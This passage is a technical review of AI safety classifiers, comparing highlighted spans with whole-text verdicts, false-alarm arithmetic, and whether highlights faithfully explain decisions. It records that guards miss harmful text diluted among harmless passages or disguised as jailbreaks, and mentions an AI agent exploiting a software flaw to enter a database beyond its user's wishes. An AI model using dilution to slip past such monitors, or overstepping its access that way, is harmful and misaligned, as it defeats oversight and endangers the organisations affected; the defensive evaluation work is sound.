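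The amount of harmful text had a similar effect when Chu and colleagues had models translate inputs of about 1,000 tokens. When harmful material made up a tenth of the input instead of all of it, four of the six models let it through more often, by 29 to 49 percentage points. Their results on position were different, though. Llama 3 was most likely to translate the harmful part when it was in the middle of five passages, and some models were least likely to translate it when it was at the end. Models had to list sentences in one study and translate text in the other, so there may be no general rule about where harmful text is easiest to miss.

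### Whether to split the text

The obvious remedy is to split a long text into short parts, so that a harmful passage makes up more of what the classifier reads and can't be far from the beginning. Chu and colleagues tested this by placing each of the 94 hateful texts second among four passages, the other three from news sites, and having a classifier check either the whole input or parts of up to 300 words. The table shows how many of the texts GPT-5.2 then translated into harmful answers.

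| Classifier | Hateful text alone | Among news passages, checked as a whole | Among news passages, checked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

When three news passages were added, every version of Llama Guard missed most of the hateful texts, but splitting the input caught many of them again. OpenAI's service lost little accuracy on the longer input, so whole-text verdicts don't necessarily fail this way. The test included no wholly harmless documents, so it can't show how many false alarms splitting would add.

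Ghorbanpour and Fraser's results suggest that an any-span rule, which classifies a document as unsafe if any span is flagged, could misclassify many harmless documents. When their models classified sentences one at a time, they missed few harmful ones but flagged too many harmless ones. On the toxic comments, Qwen2.5 caught 94 percent of the harmful sentences with a precision of 47 percent, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 13 percent of the harmless sentences. If its errors were independent, the any-span rule would classify about 93 percent of harmless twenty-sentence documents as unsafe.

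Processing sentences together reduced this tendency. When only 5 to 10 percent of the sentences were harmful, Llama 3 had a slightly higher macro F1 on hate speech and offensive language if it was given many sentences at once. From about 25 percent upwards, classifying them one at a time worked better. Most real traffic contains little harm, which favours classifying longer passages over single sentences.

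The experiment also favored splitting because its sentences were unrelated, so dividing them lost no context. In a real conversation, separating "My ex has changed her email password" from the question about security answers would remove the only evidence of what the user wants.

The two studies support splitting a text into parts of a few hundred words to detect harm located in a particular passage, with a stricter threshold for each part than for a short message. They don't support dropping the check on the whole text, since only that check can catch a harmful purpose spread over several parts. The models in the long-input study were small and are now old, so the size of these effects on current models is uncertain.

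### Misuse across many requests

When the harm lies in a pattern of requests, the classifier has to look beyond a single text. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards does this for business customers that don't want the provider to keep their data. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports on its public beta in November 2026.

Earlier safeguards for such customers screened each request separately. Under the new scheme, the customer stores its prompts and responses in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, and automated systems look for patterns across them. Pogorelec gives the example of an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

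The scheme can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond what its user wanted, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. In such a case the user's request may be innocent, so marking words in it would locate the harm in the wrong place.

When the system finds a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case. The report contains no prompts or responses, so it can't show a highlighted passage. Security staff have to look up the conversations in their own logs. For this kind of misuse, the nearest equivalent of a span would be a list of the requests that form the pattern, with their times and accounts.

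Anthropic leaves out the text because many of the customers work under rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. Help Net Security explains that they objected to Anthropic's employees reviewing their conversations, not to review itself, so Anthropic leaves the reading to the customer's own staff, who already have clearance.

Looking for patterns does not replace checks on single texts. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes how the company found and banned several groups of abusers, including one that ran influence networks for multiple clients. It used two methods for analysing large numbers of conversations, Clio and hierarchical summarisation, together with classifiers that check individual requests and replies. A verdict or marked span from such a classifier can contribute to the larger analysis, but is not enough to establish the pattern. Anthropic's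 announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so customers can't yet tell how many patterns the safeguards miss or how many ordinary projects they will flag.

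## Precision and accuracy: how the two formats are scored and compared

A span can be partly right, unlike a verdict, which is either right or wrong. A detector may find the harmful phrase but miss a word at one end, and the scoring rule determines how much that mistake lowers its score.

### Scoring one span

In August 2026, Piano and colleagues published REMEDy, a dataset of language-model prompts with marked spans. Under its guidelines, annotators should, for example, mark "steal from a church" and not just "steal" in the prompt "Explain how to steal from a church". Suppose one detector marks "steal" and another marks "how to steal from a church".

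Under exact match, the strict rule from GLiNER Guard's test on personal data, both detectors get nothing.

Token F1 gives partial credit by counting tokens, much as the Toxic Spans competition counted characters. For the prediction "steal", precision is 1 and recall is 1/4, so F1 is 0.40. For the longer prediction, precision is 4/6 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.80.

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens the two spans share divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1/4 for "steal" and 4/6 for the longer prediction. Scorers often count a span as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

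| Prediction | Exact match | Token F1 | IoU | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Verdict under the any-span rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "steal" | no | 0.40 | 0.25 | no | unsafe |
| "how to steal from a church" | no | 0.80 | 0.67 | yes | unsafe |

For a single pair of spans, token F1 and IoU always rank predictions in the same order, because

F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

An IoU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 0.67. The two measures give different results over a whole test set because the IoU threshold counts each span as either right or wrong, while token F1 gives partial credit. A detector that always marked a four-word reference span plus two extra words would score 0 percent by exact match, 80 percent by token F1 and 100 percent by IoU at 0.5.

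The choice of IoU threshold can determine whether a span counts as correct. In one of REMEDy's borderline cases, the reference is "take advantage of marginalised groups in a business setting" and the model marked only the first five of its nine words. The IoU is 5/9, or about 0.56, so the span is correct at a threshold of 0.5 and wrong at 0.6. Piano and colleagues kept 0.5 because the model had captured the main meaning of the phrase.

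They added a much lower threshold when they tested their models on HateXplain, where people usually marked only a word or a short phrase. Llama 3.1 8B, a general model they had trained on REMEDy's longer spans, found 70 percent of the reference spans at an IoU of 0.5 and 95 percent at 0.1. They attributed the difference to span width, not to a failure to find the hate speech. But people marked about a quarter of the tokens in an average HateXplain post. If those tokens form one span, a detector that marked the entire post would reach an IoU of about 0.24 and pass the lower threshold. The test also measured only recall, so it didn't penalise extra marks. The 95 percent is therefore weak evidence that the model can locate hate speech.

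Nested spans complicate the count. REMEDy's annotators also mark "church" as the target of the theft, so the reference for this prompt has two spans. A detector that returns only the longer one has a recall of one half. Piano and colleagues score every model on span detection, where a predicted span only has to overlap a reference span enough, and on span classification, where it must also have the right label.

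Harmless texts have no reference span, so computing token F1 for them would mean dividing zero by zero. A common convention gives an empty prediction a score of 1 and any other prediction 0. In the code-review data, Sarker and colleagues gave harmless comments an empty list of spans and split all the comments into 39,438 sentences, of which 5,465 contain a toxic span. Under the convention, a detector that never marked a word would average 0.86 across all the sentences. Sarker and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 for the toxic tokens. This isn't comparable with the winning score of 0.71 in the Toxic Spans competition, because the competition used whole comments that raters had already called toxic.

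### One model with two very different scores

Both predictions for the church prompt lead to the right verdict. A mark on "church" alone would too, even though it misses the crime. A model can therefore have a high F1 for its verdicts and a low F1 for its spans, and the gap doesn't show which format is more accurate.

The table shows the size of the gap on REMEDy's own test prompts. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B were given only instructions, with a few examples for the spans, while the other models were trained on REMEDy. NuNER Zero, like GLiNER, is a small model built to mark names in text.

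| Model | Span detection F1 | Span classification F1 | Verdict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| GLiNER-large, trained | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| NuNER Zero, trained | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

GPT-4o-mini and GLiNER differ by three points in verdict F1 and by 26 points on labelled spans. Someone choosing between them by verdict F1 alone would miss most of the difference in what a reviewer sees.

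Much of the span error comes from wrong labels rather than wrong boundaries. The models did worst on "offensive language", where about 45 percent of their errors labeled the span "hateful or discriminatory act". This confusion doesn't change what gets blocked if an operator blocks both categories.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in guards not trained on marked spans. The researchers tested 18 guards on prompts, AI models' written reasoning and final answers. Three language models labelled each text and quoted the words that supported the label. The researchers kept a quotation only if the model that supplied it had chosen the majority label and the quotation appeared in the text as one continuous stretch. People intervened when no quotation met both conditions.

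Only three families of guards explain their decisions, so only those could be scored on evidence. On prompts, the best of them, the 8-billion-parameter YuFeng-XGuard, had a verdict F1 of 88.3 percent and a token F1 of 11.7 percent for its evidence. On the models' reasoning, its verdict F1 was lower, at 84.3 percent, but its token F1 was slightly higher, at 14.9 percent.

Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. TRACE computes

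TokenF1 = 2 × |T(ê) ∩ T(e)| / (|T(ê)| + |T(e)|)

for each text and averages the results. Here ê is the guard's evidence, e is the reference and T turns a passage into a bag of tokens, which records how often each token occurs but not where. Ignoring positions makes the measure lenient. Length can make it harsh. If a guard wrote a 40-word explanation that contained "steal from a church" and no other words from the reference, it would score 2 × 4 / 44, or 18 percent, although a reader would see at once which passage it meant. TRACE also asks for evidence when the right verdict is "safe", as it is for 43 percent of the prompts, and it is hard to say which words make a harmless question harmless. The scores show that these guards don't return usable spans as they stand. They don't show that the guards reached their verdicts without noticing the harmful passage.

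### False alarms in long texts

Under the any-span rule, false alarms add up with length, as in the earlier example of a hundred-sentence transcript. If a detector wrongly marks a share p of harmless passages and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless text of n passages with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1 percent and 200 passages, P is 18 percent. To hold P at 1 percent, the operator would need p = 1 − 0.99^(1/200), which is about 0.005 percent, or one harmless passage in 20,000. Such a low rate is hard to measure, since a test on 200,000 harmless passages would produce only about ten errors. With a threshold strict enough to achieve it, the classifier would also miss more harmful passages.

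Real errors aren't independent. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured how fast false alarms actually accumulate. They took short harmful and harmless samples from 17 safety benchmarks and hid each one in Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Then they cut each input into passages, ran a guard on each passage and called the whole input unsafe if the guard flagged any passage. Their test included harmless documents, which Chu and colleagues left out when they tested splitting.

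The table gives the false-positive rate with 64-word passages, averaged over six guards.

| Length of text (words) | Passages | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 21.8% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 30.8% |
| 4,096 | 64 | 44.3% |
| 16,384 | 256 | 64.2% |
| 32,768 | 512 | 75.5% |

The false positive rate was 14.2 percent when a 256-word text was not split. This is high because the harmless samples come from safety benchmarks, and many of them were written to look suspicious.

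The share of texts flagged rises more slowly with length than the formula predicts. The increase from 4 to 16 passages corresponds to an error rate of about 1 percent per added passage. If errors were independent, that rate would leave almost no 512-passage texts unflagged, but a quarter of them passed. The errors evidently cluster, perhaps because a few of the six guards produce most of them.

False alarms could be more common in ordinary traffic than in the table, though, because the table counts them in filler text that had already been screened. Chen and colleagues had first removed every stretch of the Wikipedia text that any of a set of guards called unsafe.

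Whole-text verdicts have the opposite weakness. In the same study, guards that judged each text as a whole kept almost the same false-positive rate as texts grew longer, but they missed more harmful texts. Across 15 guards and settings, the share of harmful texts they caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between 256 and 32,768 words. Llama Guard 3 fell from 66 to 15 percent, and WildGuard fell from 86 percent to almost zero. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard was the steadiest, falling from 84 to 69 percent.

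Length alone explains only part of this. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the harmful sample, detection fell by 18 points instead of 51. The main cause is dilution, the harmful passage's shrinking share of the text. In six guards, they found that as the text grew, the model's attention to the harmful passage while forming its verdict dropped to between a third and a fifth of its earlier value, and the logit for "unsafe" fell relative to the logit for "safe". When they hid everything except the harmful passage from the model, detection on the longer texts rose from 48 to 70 percent.

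Neither format is more accurate at every length. On texts of 256 words, the six guards had a slightly higher F1 when they judged the text whole (82.7 percent) than with the best way of splitting it (81.9 percent). At 32,768 words, F1 was 40.2 percent for whole-text verdicts and between 76 and 78 percent for splitting.

Longer passages reduce the trade-off. With 512-word passages, the longest texts had 64 passages rather than 512, their false-positive rate fell from 75.5 to 34.9 percent, and F1 rose by a point.

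Chen and colleagues combine the formats. Their system first runs the guard on the whole text. It accepts an "unsafe" verdict, but after a "safe" verdict it splits the text into passages whose size depends on the text's length and on whether it is a prompt or a response. This raised average F1 on their main test from 64.9 to 82.0 percent, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 16.9 to 29.4 percent and used almost three times as much computation on the longest texts.

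### What happens when harm is rare

That gain in F1 owes something to the make-up of the test, in which 58 percent of the texts are harmful. Precision depends on the share of harmful texts π, the recall R and the false-positive rate F:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The published averages imply a recall of roughly 53 percent for the whole-text verdict and 84 percent for the combined system. If only one text in a hundred were harmful, precision would be about 3 percent for both. The combined system would catch far more harmful texts, but it would also wrongly flag about 290 of every 1,000 harmless ones, compared with 170 for the whole-text verdict. Real traffic contains fewer suspicious-looking texts than this test does, so an operator should see better figures, but the trade-off would remain.

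The table applies the formula to a better classifier, with a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

| Share of harmful texts | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% |
| 7% | 85.8% |
| 1% | 44.7% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% |

Some popular measures don't show how precision depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are harmful. The area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), for example, is the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful text higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't change with the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes this point about systems that detect faked voices and video. One defence's precision varied more than tenfold between base rates, while its ROC AUC would have stayed the same. Even a defence that let 99.9 percent of legitimate interactions through reached a precision of only 47.4 percent when one interaction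 in a thousand was an attack. The paper recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, which would suit safety classifiers too.

Long texts and rare harm both lower precision, and their effects compound. Suppose the detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per passage is run on 200-passage texts, one in a hundred of which is harmful, and catches 90 percent of the harmful ones. Fewer than 5 percent of the texts it flags will be harmful. With the same recall and a false-positive rate of 1 percent per whole text, almost half would be.

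*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small Polish safety classifier and compares it with others on 3,000 real user prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Guard | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 66 | 19 | 77.7% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 65 | 141 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 66 | 515 | 11.4% |

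The three guards found about the same number of harmful prompts but differed in how many harmless ones they flagged. The comparison favours Bielik Guard, because its designers judged the results by their own five categories. A flagged prompt that breaks only Qwen's broader policy would therefore count as a false alarm.

A change that improves a classifier can lower its score on a benchmark. After Wróbel and colleagues corrected the threshold for crime in their smaller model, its precision on user prompts rose from 67.3 to 77.7 percent. The same change lowered its F1 on Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts, from 0.817 to 0.712, because the model caught fewer of them.

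*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) shows that that benchmark can reveal little about false alarms. About 97 percent of its prompts concern crime, so a classifier that labelled every text "crime" and nothing else would score 0.910 on micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories. When Górski and colleagues set their model's thresholds on this data, the model flagged crime in every safe text they gave it. Thresholds set on balanced data fixed this, but the model then caught fewer of the disguised requests.

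### Training the same model with and without spans

To compare the formats fairly, researchers would train the same model on the same prompts, once with verdicts and once with spans, and then score only the verdicts. REMEDy makes this comparison possible, and its main experiment is close to it.

Piano and colleagues compiled 6,011 prompts, about half of them harmful. They took 5,287 from six existing collections and added 724 that a language model had paraphrased. Annotators choose from 21 labels for the spans. Fourteen are for harmful content, such as "crime act" or "illicit drug", and six are for its target, such as "target location". The last, "harmless", is for words that look harmful but aren't, such as "kill the lights" in "How do I kill the lights?"

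Each prompt also has an overall label of "malicious", "benign" or "doubtful", depending on the collection it came from. "Doubtful" prompts are harmless but contain alarming words. People marked the spans in the first 1,000 prompts and used them to refine the guidelines. For the other prompts, a language model proposed spans, a filter removed invented quotations, and people corrected the remaining spans.

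The researchers trained four general language models to output the overall label and a list of spans, using 5,111 prompts for training and 900 for testing in each of three splits. They then retrained three of the models in two reduced versions, one that learned only a benign-or-malicious label and one that also learned the spans, except the "harmless" ones.

The main test was OR-Bench-Hard. All its prompts are harmless, so accuracy is the share the model does not flag, and a model that never flagged anything would score 1. The other columns give F1 for verdicts.

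| Model | Training | OR-Bench-Hard accuracy | WildGuard test F1 | Aegis F1 | ToxicChat F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | labels only | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | labels and harmful spans | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | labels and all spans | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | labels only | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | labels and harmful spans | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
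| Mistral 7B | labels and all spans | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | labels only | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | labels and harmful spans | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | labels and all spans | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Training on all spans reduced over-refusal in every model. Llama went from flagging 32 percent of harmless prompts to flagging 17 percent, while Mistral improved by only four points.

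Most of the benefit for Llama and Gemma came from the "harmless" spans. Harmful spans alone helped Llama and Mistral a little and made Gemma worse, while adding harmless spans raised Llama's score by ten points and Gemma's by eighteen. This makes sense because a model that has to mark "kill the lights" as harmless can't rely on the rule that "kill" means danger. The usual span data, which marks only the offending words, would therefore have produced little of this improvement.

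Full span training lowered F1 by two points for all three models on WildGuard's test set, which shares no source with REMEDy. It lowered F1 by one or two points on Aegis, and on ToxicChat it raised F1 in some cases and lowered it in others.

An operator would also get fewer false alarms on one test and slightly lower F1 on others by raising a classifier's threshold. Piano and colleagues compare the three versions without adjusting them, so each has its own balance between false alarms and misses. To show that spans make a model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, and not just more lenient, they would need to set all the versions to the same false-positive rate and compare how many harmful prompts each one caught.

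The versions differ in their labels as well as their spans. The label-only model learned two overall labels, whereas the full model learned three, including "doubtful" for the kind of prompt that OR-Bench-Hard contains. Some of the gain may come from that third label rather than from marking spans. Testing a label-only model with three labels would have separated the two effects.

OR-Bench-Hard is also closer to the training data than WildGuard's test set is. REMEDy includes 760 safe prompts from another part of OR-Bench, so the models were trained on prompts of the same type, although not on the test prompts. All three versions had this advantage, but only the full version learned from the harmless spans in those 760 prompts.

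The fully trained Gemma's accuracy on OR-Bench-Hard is 0.75 in the main results but 0.82 in the comparison of the three versions, and the difference is unexplained. If 0.75 is right, spans improved Gemma's accuracy by 7 points over labels alone instead of 14. The two figures for Llama differ by only one point, and those for Mistral are the same.

Even if these results hold, they are better evidence for training on spans than for reporting them. The instructions put the overall label before the spans. If the model writes them in that order, the spans can't influence its verdict on that text, so the improvement must come from what it learned in training. An operator could therefore train a classifier on spans and have it output only the label.

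### Disguised requests and conversations

Piano and colleagues trained GLiNER and NuNER models that output only spans, so these models are a closer test of span detection by itself. Their verdicts follow the any-span rule, ignoring "harmless" spans. The table compares these models with classifiers that output verdicts and with the trained Gemma, which outputs both. WildGuard's test set has one part with plainly worded prompts and another with adversarial, jailbreak-style prompts.

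| Classifier | Output | ToxicChat F1 | OR-Bench-Hard accuracy | WildGuard F1, plain | WildGuard F1, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuNER Zero | spans | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GLiNER-large | spans | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | verdict | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | verdict | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | verdict and spans | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

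The two span models do better than DuoGuard, a verdict classifier of roughly similar size, on plain prompts but far worse on adversarial ones. Llama Guard 3 beats both span models on both parts of the test set, although Piano and colleagues write that the span models still outperform current guards there. The span models do outperform the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, which scores 0.41 on the adversarial part.

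The output format may not be the cause. DuoGuard's designers trained it on different data and used reinforcement learning, while the span models learned from about 5,000 prompts. Gemma learned from the same prompts and did well, but it already scored 0.77 on the adversarial part before training on REMEDy, so most of its skill with disguised requests came from the original model. A version of GLiNER trained on the same prompts with labels only would show whether marking spans makes a small model easier to fool, but the researchers didn't train one.

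The span models' marking scores also depend on what counts as an error. When a model had to mark harmless trigger phrases such as "kill the lights", NuNER's F1 for span detection was 0.75, against 0.82 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. When the scorers also accepted an empty list for such prompts, the figures were 0.86 and 0.87. A small model can thus find harmful phrases about as well as a much larger one, and mainly has trouble marking phrases that only look harmful. Marking those may not matter to an operator who needs to know what to remove.

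Piano and colleagues also tested their trained language models on CoSafe, a set of 1,400 conversations whose last message looks harmless until one reads the earlier ones. These conversations resemble the case of the user who mentions an ex's new password and then asks about security answers. The models received the full conversation and were asked to accept or reject the last message and support the decision with spans. After training, accuracy was 30 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1 8B, 17 for Mistral and 10 for Gemma, although REMEDy contains no conversations.

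The researchers credit the spans for this improvement, but their results can't isolate the spans' effect. They compared models trained on REMEDy against the same models with no safety training beyond their makers' own. A model trained only on REMEDy's labels might have gained just as much, but the researchers did not test the label-only versions on CoSafe. The test conversations, as described, also all conceal a harmful request, so a model could raise its accuracy by rejecting more often.

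## Whether a highlighted span shows why the classifier decided

A classifier can highlight exactly the words a person would choose and still have reached its verdict for another reason. Suppose someone posts "We finna beat you, idiot", where "finna" is African American English for "about to". A classifier gives the post a toxicity score of 0.92 and highlights "idiot", and a reviewer agrees. But suppose most of the score comes from "finna", which the classifier has learned to associate with toxic posts. It may then flag "We finna eat" too, and the reviewer could not have learned this from the highlight on the first post.

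The highlight on "idiot" is plausible but not faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because people will rely on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

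The post is invented, but language models do give explanations like this. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found cases where a model's explanation hid the influence of social bias on its answer, and others where the explanation misreported which medical evidence had affected the answer.

### Two deletion tests

A reviewer can't see faithfulness by looking at a highlight, so researchers test it by changing the text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out the two usual tests as part of a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales. Let m(x) be the score that the model gives its chosen label on the full text x, and let r be the highlighted span. Then

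comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the classifier scores the full text 0.92, the text without the span 0.30 and the span alone 0.85, comprehensiveness is 0.62 and sufficiency is 0.07. Both are good results. Despite the name, lower sufficiency is better, because it means the span alone nearly reproduces the full-text score.

The "finna" post shows why both tests are useful. The word "idiot" might score 0.85 by itself, since the classifier has presumably learned that insults are toxic, so the highlight would pass the sufficiency test. But if deleting "idiot" lowered the post's score only to 0.88, comprehensiveness would be 0.04, and the developer would know to look for another cause.

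In DeYoung and colleagues' results, the more plausible of two explanation methods scored lower on a measure of faithfulness. They explained one classifier of film reviews with attention weights and with LIME. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked (0.42 against 0.28, where 1 is perfect), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13). Randomly chosen words had a comprehensiveness of 0.06.

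The known weakness of these tests is that cut-up text is unlike anything the model was trained on. Deleting the harmful span from the shop message leaves "Also, how do I ?", and the score may fall because the sentence is broken. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that a model's output on such text depends partly on accidents like the random initial values of its weights. They propose changing the training process to deal with this.

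*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several other remedies. Researchers can retrain the model on texts with the words removed, fill the gap with something realistic, or delete the same number of random words for comparison. Matton avoids gaps by having a second language model change one feature of the input while keeping the text natural. In the invented post, the second model would replace "finna" with "about to", and researchers would check whether the score drops.

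A developer can also artificially inflate comprehensiveness scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised the score of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 on a dataset of medical trials, while the model's F1 stayed at 58.2. The method detects which inputs have had words removed and changes the model's output only on those. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a span shows why the classifier decided if the developer has tuned the classifier to get that score.

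### Spans attributed after the verdict

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, compared the words that LIME and SHAP selected for a verdict classifier with those marked by LEG, a small guard trained to highlight words itself. On the Aegis 2.0 test set, the larger version of LEG had an F1 of 79.6 percent for unsafe words, compared with 45.9 percent for SHAP and 31.7 percent for LIME. They conclude that methods applied after the verdict are less effective.

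That conclusion holds for plausibility. The reference words came from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to explain both why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu kept its word choices only when it rejected whichever premise was false, and people who checked them largely agreed. LEG was trained on labels made the same way, whereas LIME and SHAP had no such training.

LIME may well be the better choice for faithfulness. In DeYoung and colleagues' tests, it had higher comprehensiveness than attention or gradients (another way of measuring each word's influence) on six of the seven datasets. LIME has an advantage in this test because it chooses words by deleting them, which is also how the test scores them. But a developer who suspects that "finna" is raising scores needs to know how the score changes when the word is deleted, even if LIME's highlights look untidy to a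 reviewer.

### Spans generated beside the verdict

Like GLiNER Guard, LEG has one encoder with separate heads for the verdict and the highlights. The verdict head need not rely on the words that the other head marks.

Islam and Surdeanu tested the connection between highlights and verdicts by masking the highlighted words LEG was most confident about and classifying the prompt again. The table gives the verdict F1, in percent, for the larger LEG model trained and tested on prompts from the same dataset.

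| Dataset | Full prompt | One word masked | Two words masked | Three words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.8 | 66.1 | 50.3 | 37.8 |
| ToxicChat | 79.8 | 70.9 | 63.2 | 56.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

Islam and Surdeanu take this to confirm that the highlights are faithful. The Aegis result is strong, but on WildGuardMix the classifier still reached most of its verdicts without its three top-ranked words. WildGuardMix includes many jailbreak prompts, which tend to be long and spread the request over more text. The table also has no row for masking three random words, so it doesn't show how much of the drop would come from masking any three words.

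Even a large drop in the score when the highlighted words are masked shows only that the verdict depends on those words, not that the highlights include everything it depends on. If someone masks "pipe bomb" in "How do I build a pipe bomb?", the rest of the question is harmless, and any good classifier should lower its score. Words marked by a person who had never seen the classifier would therefore pass the same test.

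A language model can also quote its evidence. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes the best case for calling a prompt safe, then the best case for calling it unsafe. It compares the two and outputs a label and the offending phrases. When the researchers deleted every quoted phrase, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data.

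The 0.56 comes from the version trained and tested on WildGuardMix. With all its quoted evidence deleted, that version still leaned slightly towards "unsafe" on average. Either its quotations had left out part of what it was using, or it was reacting to the damaged text. The researchers did not delete random phrases for comparison or test the quotations alone. They also tested only harmful prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged, so the test excludes the cases where a reviewer most needs a faithful explanation, which are those the classifier gets wrong, such as "We finna eat".

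### REMEDy's human ratings

Piano and colleagues' fully trained Gemma model also outputs a label and spans together. To find out how good the spans were as explanations, the team asked seven annotators to rate them on 100 malicious prompts, 25 from each of four datasets. Each rating covered all the spans for a prompt.

| Question | Scale | Mean | Agreement between pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
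| "Faithfulness": do the spans together justify the label "malicious"? | 1 to 3, higher is better | 2.89 | 85.7% |
| Are any spans wrong or irrelevant? | 0 to 2, lower is better | 0.28 | 69.6% |
| Are the spans clear without the full prompt? | 1 to 3, higher is better | 2.94 | 90.8% |

The annotators judged whether the spans were a good reason for the label, which is plausibility as defined here, although Piano and colleagues call it faithfulness. Nobody reran the model without the spans, and the annotators could not tell whether the model had used them. A model could have received the same 2.89 by basing its verdicts on some unrelated feature of the prompts and then marking the words a person would mark.

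The result is good as a measure of plausibility, but it is less exact than it looks. The agreement figures aren't corrected for chance, and chance agreement is high when nearly everyone gives the top mark. If every "faithfulness" rating was a 2 or a 3, a mean of 2.89 implies chance agreement of about 80 percent, and the observed 85.7 percent corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.27. The annotators mostly liked the spans but didn't agree much on which prompts had the weaker ones.

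Piano and colleagues convert the mean rating of 0.28, on a scale from 0 to 2, to 14.1 percent of the maximum and conclude that wrong or irrelevant spans are rare. But that mean implies that between 14 and 28 percent of the ratings indicated some problem. All the prompts were malicious, so the ratings also don't cover false alarms.

### Whether written reasons drive the verdict

ARBITER's written arguments give a reviewer more to read than its quotations do, but they don't always match its verdict. Two annotators read the arguments for 200 prompts and found that the written comparison agreed with the final label for about 85 percent of the prompts. In some of the other cases, the comparison may have reached no clear conclusion, since about 15 percent of the arguments did not fully follow the instructions.

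Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, found that the verdict of another guard that reasons before it decides sometimes contradicted its reasoning. The guard sometimes answered "safe" after its reasoning had identified a harmful request, and "unsafe" after its reasoning had supported a harmless reading. They reduced both errors by training on examples in which the verdict followed from the reasoning. This makes the reasoning and verdict agree more often, but a model can also produce matching reasons for a decision it has already made.

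Some evidence suggests that a guard's verdict depends little on the reasoning it writes. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, had a guard rewrite its reasoning several times for the same input, and the majority verdict changed on only about 5 percent of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 2.5 percent of verdicts on text changed in a similar test. But if most inputs were clear cases, different lines of reasoning would lead to the same verdict even if the guard relied on them.

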